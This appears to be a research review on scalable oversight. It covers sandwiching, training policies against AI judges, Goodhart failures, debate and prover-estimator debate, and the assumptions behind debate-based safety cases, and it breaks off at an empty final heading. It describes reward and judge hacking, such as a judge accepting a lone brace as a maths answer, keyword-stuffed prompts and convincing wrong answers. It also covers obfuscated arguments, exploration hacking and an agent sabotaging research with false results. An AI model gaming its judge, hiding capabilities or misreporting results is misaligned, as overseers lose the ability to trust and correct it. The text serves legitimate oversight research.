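# Testing AI oversight once versus training a model against the overseer

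## Testing an overseer and training against one

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let a weaker supervisor judge or train a more capable AI model. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to continue text. People then compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes wrong when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, which is why developers need scalable oversight.

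That situation is already common. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in "vibe coding", where a user asks for software in ordinary language and a model writes it. Many users can neither specify what they need nor check the code, because they lack the expertise or the time. More capable models will widen the range of such tasks, possibly to work that no human specialist can check.

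The *policy* is the model under oversight. The *overseer* is the person, reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) or other language model that approves the policy's outputs. A *judge* is an overseer that gives a verdict or score on an answer or a debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between two things people may want from an overseer: a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy, and a mechanism that catches false statements when the model makes them. An overseer that is good at catching a model's current mistakes can still be a poor one to train against, because training changes which mistakes the model makes.

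### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to study because if nobody can check a model's work, nobody can check whether the oversight succeeded. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned her proposal into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers practise overseeing a model on a task where it already outperforms ordinary people but not specialists. The method is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and social media chatter. The test is whether people without medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without help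 from clinicians or medical literature.

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Researchers choose a task and a model that has most of the knowledge the task needs, but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks.
2. Non-experts use an oversight technique to get reliable performance out of the model. They may use the model itself, but nothing from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
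3. The non-experts look at what they got and try again, until they are convinced that the model does the task well. Bowman and colleagues call this cycle the inner loop.
4. Only then do the experts come in. They review the resulting model and compare it with one that they have supervised themselves.
5. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the whole procedure. This outer loop ends with a verdict on whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

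The non-experts represent the position everyone will be in with future models, and the experts provide a check that won't be available then. The programme succeeds if people can eventually run the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

The paradigm puts no limit on what the non-experts do in the inner loop, so they may train the model as well as prompt it. In Cotra's version, the product is a changed model that performs well on its own. For their own first study, Bowman and colleagues made two simplifications that they describe as departures from the original proposal. They replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing test, and they used a *static model*, meaning that participants talked to an assistant through a chat window and could neither inspect it nor fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). The participants answered difficult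 exam questions, and questions about long stories under a time limit. Participants using the assistant did better than either the participants or the assistant did alone, but the assistant itself did not change.

Bowman and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that if people can reliably get good answers from a static model, that is nearly as encouraging as success in the full design, because a developer could probably train the model on those answers. Their argument depends heavily on this last step, and they list among the limits of their results that they did not examine what such fine-tuning would do. RLHF had already shaped the assistant to please raters in general, but nothing in the experiment rewarded it for convincing these participants, as a training run that used their approval as its target would.

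Some more recent work includes both stages. Zhou and colleagues ran a sandwiching test in which non-expert users answered simple multiple-choice questions about a website they wanted, and the system turned the answers into a professional requirements document. Most of these users were simulated by another language model. The researchers kept the models fixed during the test, then used the users' feedback as a reward for training.

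### From verdict to reward

Training against an overseer repeats a short loop. The policy writes several answers to a question, the overseer scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. When the overseer is itself an AI model, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of readings that accepted it, so six acceptances gave a reward of 0.75. This model was a *frozen judge*, meaning one that does not change during training. The researchers deliberately chose a weaker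 judge because a developer may well use the previous generation of a model to train the next.

What the policy learns depends on how scores compare within a batch, and this is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets the weight

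$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, write it out. One accepted answer in eight gets a weight of about 2.5, and seven accepted answers in eight get about 0.35 each. If the judge accepts all eight, the weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

A judge can be accurate on a fixed test and still work poorly as a source of reward in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed set of test answers but gave nearly the same score to every candidate within a group during training. Training against a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose scores varied more, produced a better policy. The score inspection covered only eight groups per judge, so it diagnoses one case and doesn't establish a general rule, but the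 mechanism is clear from the formula.

In a *one-off test*, researchers collect answers from a policy that has not been trained against the overseer and measure how well the overseer sorts them. The answers therefore do not depend on the overseer's weaknesses, and an error on one answer in ten thousand hardly changes its score. In training, the same error can become more frequent, because each time the policy produces that answer, the reward makes it more common.

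A judge can do well in a static test and still have flaws that training could exploit. One judge studied by Lyu and colleagues had a static accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to 63% of a set of mathematics problems. This flaw has little effect on static accuracy because ordinary policies rarely give such answers. Of 174,760 answers from the policy before training, 19 fell into any of fourteen such degenerate patterns. Because these answers were so rare, the policy did not find the patterns on its own within 300 training steps, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings in its earlier fine-tuning data to study which ones training would amplify.

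### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

*Goodhart's law* is the general form of this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized this into the familiar wording that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In AI, for example, when a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the score keeps rising but becomes an increasingly poor measure of ability on new questions.

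*Reward hacking* is when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. When the signal comes from a judge, this is usually called judge hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example in which an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the score a judge gave to the agent's reasoning. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer produced instructions that wrapped every explanation in a meaningless stock preamble full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

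How far a policy will go in this direction depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly selection or training favours outputs that score well with the overseer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines this pressure precisely for a score that stands in for a true goal. Selection keeps only the top share $\alpha$ of candidates by score, and the pressure increases as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. Whether the true goal rises or falls as this happens depends on how the score's errors are distributed.

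The simplest way to apply pressure in practice is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the overseer scores highest. In one of their baselines, Bowman and colleagues sampled 20 lines of reasoning from the model for each question and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Best-of-N exploits whatever errors the scorer makes on those samples, but the model that produced them doesn't change from one question to the next. It therefore falls between a one-off test and reinforcement learning.

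### Consultancy and debate

Much of the literature uses two ways of helping a judge answer a question, such as one about a short story the judge has not read. In *consultancy*, one model that has read the story argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. In *debate*, two models that have read the story argue for different answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's case. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both across nine tasks. In standard consultancy, the researchers assign the model its answer, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses, which is closer to what a trained model would do in use.

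Debate was always meant as a way to train models. Bowman and colleagues remark that prompting two copies of a model to disagree only approximates it, since the full method needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use such an objective in their mathematics experiment, where the critic receives a reward of $1-r$ if the model that wrote the solution receives $r$. The 2024 experiments involved no training. The researchers acknowledged that, in theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's signal, so they treated the judge's accuracy without training as a proxy for how useful that signal would be.

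### Judge accuracy and policy accuracy

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth. *Policy accuracy* is how often the policy's own answers are correct, whatever the judge makes of them. Write $a$ for policy accuracy, $t$ for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ for its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On a set of answers that the judge accepts or rejects one at a time,

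$$\text{judge accuracy} = a\,t + (1-a)(1-f).$$

Policy accuracy is part of the formula for judge accuracy, so judge accuracy never measures the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, a deliberately naive protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small check on school mathematics, a strong model argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would be more than 90% accurate. If a policy is right only 20% of the time, a judge that rejects every answer is 80% accurate, but the policy can't learn from its rewards because they are all the same.

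They propose measuring how much better the model would score by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, instead of how often the judge is right. This is closer to measuring an incentive, but it still relies on models that researchers have told to argue each side, not on models that have become good at arguing either side through training.

The two accuracies can diverge quickly during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it on those verdicts. Zhou measured correctness with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training used. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. By the formula above, the rates that Zhou reports for one of the runs imply that judge accuracy fell from about 48%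 to about 27%. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap was much smaller when the model could reason at length, so these figures show a possible outcome rather than a typical one.

Whether the judge's accuracy or the policy's matters more depends on what reaches the user. If every answer passes through the judge first, the judge's accuracy matters a great deal. But the usual purpose of training is to release the policy without the judge. Users then benefit if training has made the policy's answers more correct, not just more persuasive, regardless of how well the judge did in a test. Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, describes this as the main gap in the field in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He says studies have shown that a supervisor can become more accurate, while the aim is to train models that are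 more accurate themselves.

### The question and the evidence

An oversight method that works in a one-off test may not work when a developer trains a model to win the overseer's approval. Ideally, an experiment would test this on tasks that nobody can check, but measuring the result requires a way to check them, so the available evidence falls short in different ways. Theory can identify the conditions under which pressure on a flawed measure helps or harms, but not which conditions hold for a given model. One-off tests show whether a method helps a judge at all, and best-of-N selection adds some pressure without changing the model. Experiments with human raters have the right kind of overseer but are slow and expensive, and developers of deployed products seldom have an answer key.

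Training runs on mathematics problems bear most directly on the question because the answers can be checked independently of the overseer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies against frozen judges and found that the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy barely moved, with no pairing of policy and judge gaining more than 0.04. Flat accuracy might mean only that the policies had nothing left to learn, so such runs also need a control. Rewarding the larger policy for truly correct answers raised its accuracy by 0.054, so it had a little room to improve. The same control had no detectable effect on the smaller policy, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges.

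Training runs on writing or advice have no answer key, so researchers use a stronger AI judge as the standard. Results in this setting conflict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that judges that reason before scoring do better in static tests, but that this ranking often reverses once the judges supply the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports almost the opposite. In its experiments, policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving when scored by a stronger judge, while policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking.

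## What theory says about optimizing against an overseer

Theorists model the overseer in two ways. In the simpler approach, they treat it as a fixed measurement and study what happens to that measurement as a policy gets better at scoring well on it. In work on debate, they treat it as the judge of a game between two AI models and study whether telling the truth is the best way to win.

### How a fixed measure goes wrong

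Goodhart's law covers several different failures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both describe. With an AI judge as the measure, they look like this:

- *Regressional Goodhart.* The score and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. In best-of-N selection, some of the winners will be answers that the judge misread.
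- *Extremal Goodhart.* Strong optimization produces outputs unlike the ones for which the correlation held. The lone opening brace that one of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted as the answer to mathematics problems belongs here.
- *Causal Goodhart.* The score and the goal go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the goal. Suppose correct solutions often end with a line that checks the result. A policy that learns to add such a line will please the judge without becoming more correct.
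- *Adversarial Goodhart.* Somebody games the measure on purpose, as a policy might if it had worked out what the judge looks for.

A one-off test handles regressional errors well. If researchers know that the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, they can discount its verdicts accordingly. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional error the easiest of the four failures to beat. The same test can detect almost no extremal errors like the opening brace. These errors also tend to appear without warning, since behaviour can change sharply once optimization passes a certain strength.

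The harm from optimizing a measure harder depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If huge errors are rare but not negligible (a "long tail"), the highest-scoring outputs may owe their scores more to error than to quality. The paper calls the law *weak* when optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal.

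This result suits reward models, whose scores usually have no upper limit. A judge that answers only yes or no can't be off by a huge amount. It can only accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, which makes the arithmetic simple enough to do in full.

### Acceptance and accuracy

As before, let $a$ be policy accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge accepts $at$ of all answers rightly and $(1-a)f$ of them wrongly, so its acceptance rate is $p = at + (1-a)f$. Zhou subtracts policy accuracy from both sides, which gives

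$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The left side is the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is. On the right, $1-t$ is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Accepting wrong answers widens the gap, and rejecting right answers narrows it. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$.

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge accepts $0.54 + 0.04 = 58\%$ of all answers, and 93% of those are right, which would satisfy most developers. Then suppose training makes the policy's mistakes more convincing, so that the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers too. The table compares this policy with one that training has made right every time.

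| | Policy accuracy | False-positive rate | Acceptance rate | Judge accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 58% | 90% | 93% |
| Mistakes become convincing | 60% | 90% | 90% | 58% | 60% |
| Policy becomes always right | 100% | none to accept | 90% | 90% | 100% |

A developer without an answer key sees only the acceptance rate, which rises from 58% to 90% in both cases, and so cannot tell a useless training run from a perfect one. By the end of the useless run, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. An accepted answer is then no more likely to be right than any other, and the reward no longer favours correct answers.

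This can happen even when the judge is accurate at the start. A typical right answer then gets an average reward of 0.9 and a typical wrong one 0.1, so on a question the policy can learn to solve, solving it gets a high reward. But a wrong answer that the judge is certain to accept gets 1, slightly more than a typical right answer. On questions the policy can't solve, it can raise its reward only by making its wrong answers more convincing. The number of questions of each kind depends on the policy, so it can't be derived from the formula and has to be measured in a training run.

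A gap of zero doesn't show that the judge is accurate either, because wrongly accepted answers and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out. In the example, a judge that accepted 15% of the wrong answers would have an acceptance rate of exactly 60%, equal to the policy's accuracy.

No experiment could contradict the bound of $1-a$, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because $p - a \le 1 - a$ only means that the judge can't accept more than all of the answers. An experiment could contradict the further claim that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged and pushes $p - a$ close to the bound. The bound is still useful for working out where the danger lies. A policy that is right 97% of the time can look at most three points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better. But scalable oversight is for tasks on which nobody can measure $a$, so a developer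 who needs the bound usually can't calculate it.

Zhou also proposes a warning sign that a developer can compute before training if an answer key exists: the initial false-positive rate multiplied by $1-a$. For the worked example this is only 0.04. Zhou intends it for ranking settings, not for forecasting, and it is a poor guide to how much a strict judge's false-positive rate can rise. In runs with models of three sizes, the judge that began with the lowest false-positive rate (0.44) ended with the highest (0.93).

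### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and accept an answer only if all of them do. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and err independently, only 0.8% of wrong answers will get past all three. Zhou argues that this protection fails when the judges respond to the same thing. Suppose each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Suppose also that once $s$ is known, the judges' verdicts are independent of each other. Write $f_i$ for judge $i$'s overall false-positive rate, which is the average of $q_i(s)$ over all wrong answers. For a panel of $n$ judges, a standard inequality for functions that rise together then gives

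$$\text{average of } q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_n(s) \;\ge\; f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n.$$

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what the panel would achieve if the judges erred independently.

Suppose 20% of wrong answers are slick and each judge accepts them with probability 0.8, while the other 80% are clumsy and each judge accepts them with probability 0.05. Each judge's false-positive rate is still 20%, but all three accept about 10% of the wrong answers, instead of the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent. If training then makes all of the policy's wrong answers slick, each judge accepts 80% of them and the panel accepts 51%.

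Zhou extends the argument to any *monotone* voting rule, such as majority or unanimity, in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under any such rule, except one that rejects everything, the panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible, and it approaches 1 wherever each judge's chance of accepting it approaches 1. Changing the voting rule can therefore move the threshold, but it can't enable the panel to distinguish a very plausible mistake from a right answer.

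The argument depends on its assumptions in several places.

The proof assumes that the judges all rely on one shared signal, plausibility. It doesn't apply to a panel that includes a judge that runs the code or has a reference answer, because that judge rejects some wrong answers however plausible they look. The proof also assumes that verdicts are independent once plausibility is fixed. Zhou describes this as the best case for the panel, because any leftover tendency to agree makes the panel do worse. Such agreement does hurt the panel, but judges with different specialities might disagree more often than they would by chance, and then the panel would do better than the formula predicts.

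Finally, the proof concerns mistakes that every judge is nearly sure to accept, but it can't show that a policy is able to produce them. If one judge accepts at most 30% of even the most persuasive errors, a panel that requires unanimity also accepts at most 30%. So a panel does help at any fixed level of optimization pressure, but it is still unclear how far training can move answers toward errors that every judge accepts. In Zhou's experiment, three judges from different model families individually accepted 57%, 91% and 92% of the trained policy's wrong answers. They unanimously accepted 55%, compared with the 47% expected if their errors were independent. The shared signal therefore accounts for only eight points, and most of the failure comes from the individual judges' high acceptance rates.

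Zhou derives one exception. If the judge commits to its own answer before considering the policy's, and accepts only when the two match exactly, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. Its false-positive rate then can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. A judge that solves 93% of them can wrongly accept at most 7%, and a judge with a higher measured rate must have let the policy's answer influence its own. This protection requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare. On tasks beyond the judge's ability, which are the tasks for which developers want scalable oversight, the ceiling rises towards 1 and the protection disappears.

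### Debate as a game

Debate is another way to get a signal that doesn't rise with plausibility, because it gives a second model a reason to find the first model's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a game in which two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one agent wins, the other loses. The paper's central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, but it presents this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

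A question about where to go on holiday illustrates the debate game. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would choose Bali without considering passports, and one who stopped a statement later would choose Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, and that line is informative only if each agent would have chosen a better one had it existed.

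To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that decides simple statements correctly. Without a debate, this judge can check any answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect players and enough turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and so on until a single number is left, which the judge checks. Alice therefore loses if she lies about the total, provided that Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

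That proviso is part of what *optimal play* means. The theorem covers players with unlimited computing power, and the authors call it an analogy. For real models they hope that three things will follow if the central claim holds:

1. In every *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on alone), both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
2. Gradient descent, with the model playing against itself, finds approximate equilibria and stays near them. They worry that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again.
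3. Agents trained in this way are about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

A one-off test with prompted debaters does not test any of this. The judge may do badly because the honest debater was too weak to expose a lie that a trained one would expose, or do well because the dishonest debater has not yet learned to lie well. Irving and colleagues also expect developers to skip the debate after training and use only the agent's opening answer, so the important measure is policy accuracy.

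Irving and colleagues ran a single toy experiment, in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the evidence agents reveal can't be a lie. The experiment met this condition because an agent can't misreport a pixel, but most questions about the world don't offer evidence that is this hard to fake.

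### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail because real debaters can't always find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Both debaters may know that an obfuscated argument is flawed, but neither can locate the flaw with a feasible amount of computation.

The standard example, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes from Barnes, is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and states that no interval contains a factor. Her opponent knows that at least one does, but he can't tell which and has to pick one, so he guesses. She then divides the interval he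 picked, and he guesses again.

If one subclaim in ten is false at every level, a debater who guesses which one is false will follow the false branch through six levels once in a million debates. In the usual protocol, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses or at best draws.

Training against an overseer would expose obfuscation, which a one-off test could miss. A dishonest debater can make an easy question hard with almost no effort, while finding the flaw is infeasible. A debater that has never been rewarded for winning may never try this, but once winning is rewarded, a single lucky success is enough for training to reinforce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose by itself in Barnes's earlier experiments with debate, and they take this as a sign that debates may drift towards it in some settings.

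An earlier proposal, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by requiring the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large software change, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge only needs to look at one small part.

### Prover-estimator debate

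Prover-estimator debate still follows a short path through a large argument but changes what each player has to do. The *prover* gives an answer and defends it. The *estimator* no longer has to find a flaw and instead says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover declares the estimator's current probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
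3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, that exactly one of them is false).
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the claim above. The prover earns a reward if the estimate has shifted in the direction that she declared, and loses if it has shifted the other way.
5. The prover chooses the subclaim on which she thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and steps 2 to 4 repeat on that subclaim.
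6. At the last level a human judges a simple claim, and the prover wins or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the human's verdict and whether she had named the right direction.

The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator answers that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. This is consistent with rejecting the main claim, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. When she picks a subclaim to pursue, it is probably true, and the estimator's 90% probability that it is true is off by only ten points. Her reward is proportional to that error, so it stays small. If neither player can find anything wrong with the probabilities, the estimator wins, whereas in the older protocol a flaw that nobody could find helped the dishonest side.

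However, an estimator can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its steps. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's breakdown to be *stable*. A breakdown is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In their example, two-thirds of the studies in a literature find that a drug works. Overturning a quarter of those studies, chosen at random, is enough to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of reasoning in which all $q$ steps must hold, $\rho$ equals $q$, because an error at any step breaks the conclusion.

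An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim taken by itself instead of conditional probabilities. With that definition, they prove two things about a debate with $d$ levels:

- *Completeness.* If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is stable, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does.
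- *Soundness.* For every prover strategy there is an estimator, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation, that holds her average reward to her share of correct answers times $1/\rho^{d+1}$, plus a small error. This holds even if her breakdown is unstable or obfuscated.

An honest prover can therefore lose her reward by making an unstable argument, but a dishonest prover can't gain a reward that way. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety.

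The paper also proves a result about where training should end up. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. If the prover leads, then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind her answers are right with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the assumptions are from holding exactly. This result is about the accuracy of the prover's policy, not the judge's accuracy. The paper says explicitly that it does not prove the judge can tell who is right on every question, only that the payoffs push the debaters towards correct answers on average. Measuring a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates would therefore test something the theorem doesn't cover.

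For practical training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent close to its best. A developer could also use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, because that average falls below a known threshold when the prover can't support her claims.

It is less clear from the proofs whether a training run could get near this equilibrium. With ten subclaims per level, five levels and a $\rho$ of 4, the older protocol would need on the order of $10^5$ debates to catch a single lie if the opponent picks subclaims at random, while this protocol needs about $4^5$, or a thousand, for a useful signal. This reduction exists only if $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims $q$. But the bound on the estimator's size grows as $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion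 for ten. If the bound is taken literally, the drug example, with its dozens of studies, would be stable but would need an estimator far too large to be practical.

A proof's upper bound on computation may be very loose, and a language model that is good at guessing probabilities might need far less. The soundness proof is more seriously limited because it shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one step by step, and each step requires knowing the true answers. According to the paper, nobody could actually run this procedure. So the theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

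### What the guarantees assume about training

Guarantees of this kind depend on how training goes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out the full chain of assumptions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to answer honestly. The argument depends on the following assumptions.

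1. *Near-best play.* Training must reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither side could do much better with any other policy. They offer weak evidence. Algorithms can find the equilibrium quickly in small games whose strategies fit in a table, but a debate between language models isn't such a game, and gradient descent may settle on a poorer solution. Knowledge that a model holds as a hunch may also take a very long argument to spell out.
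2. *Adequate exploration.* The models must actually try the strategies that would pay. A model could avoid this on purpose, for instance by never using a good counterargument that it didn't want training to reinforce, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't know how to get robust guarantees against it, and they count this as a major gap.
3. *Continued training.* A model that reached equilibrium in training may behave differently in use. They therefore keep the debates running after deployment and retrain the model at regular intervals with the same reward. This works only where a few errors can't do serious harm before the next update.
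4. *Good human judgement at the end of each debate.* Random errors wash out over a long training run, but systematic ones don't. They expect this to be among the hardest requirements to meet.
5. *Stability.* They leave the space for evidence blank. In prover-estimator debate a failure here should make the system less useful rather than unsafe.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

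Whether exploration makes training safer depends on the quality of the reward. A policy trained against a flawed, frozen judge is safer if it explores badly. Lyu and colleagues' policy, for example, never found its judge's loopholes unaided. A debate guarantee, however, requires a policy that has tried everything that might earn reward. If the judge at the end of the debate has a systematic weakness, thorough exploration will find it, and Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to be confident about the judge before asking for more exploration.

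One suggested check would be fairly easy to run: after training ends, the developer freezes the prover and trains the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, the estimator was already playing close to its best, and the prover probably wasn't holding back. If the reward falls sharply, training had not reached a real equilibrium, and any conclusion about honesty that relied on one is unsupported.

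Even where an equilibrium exists, training need not settle there. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, show this in a small model of a solver, which may or may not behave well, and an auditor, which decides whether to check. The solver gets some benefit $\Omega$ from misbehaving (a plausible guess pleases raters, for example), a reward $r_A$ if it behaves well or nobody checks, and a lower reward $r_M$ if an audit catches it. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching misbehaviour, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. In the ordinary case, where auditing is worthwhile but costly, the only equilibrium has both of them acting at random:

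$$p_{\text{behave}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

With $\Omega = 0.5$, $r_A = 1$, $r_M = -1$, $r_{\text{catch}} = 1$, $r_{\text{fp}} = 0.5$ and $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.25$, the auditor checks a quarter of the time and the solver misbehaves half of the time. Making the punishment much harsher, by lowering $r_M$ to $-3$, halves how often the auditor checks but doesn't change how often the solver misbehaves, because that depends only on the auditor's rewards.

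Learning also doesn't generally settle at this point. While the solver misbehaves, checking earns the auditor more reward, so the auditor learns to check more. The solver then behaves better, the auditor finds little to catch and checks less, and misbehaviour again earns the solver more reward. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should change during training.

Debate avoids part of this problem. The opponent always takes part and gains nothing by sitting out, so it has no reason to stop checking once the prover is honest. The model is a better fit for overseers whose checks take a lot of time or effort, which includes most human overseers. Even in debate, an opponent that meets only honest provers can lose its skill at catching dishonest ones for lack of practice, as Irving and colleagues feared in 2018.

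### A first attempt at training the protocol

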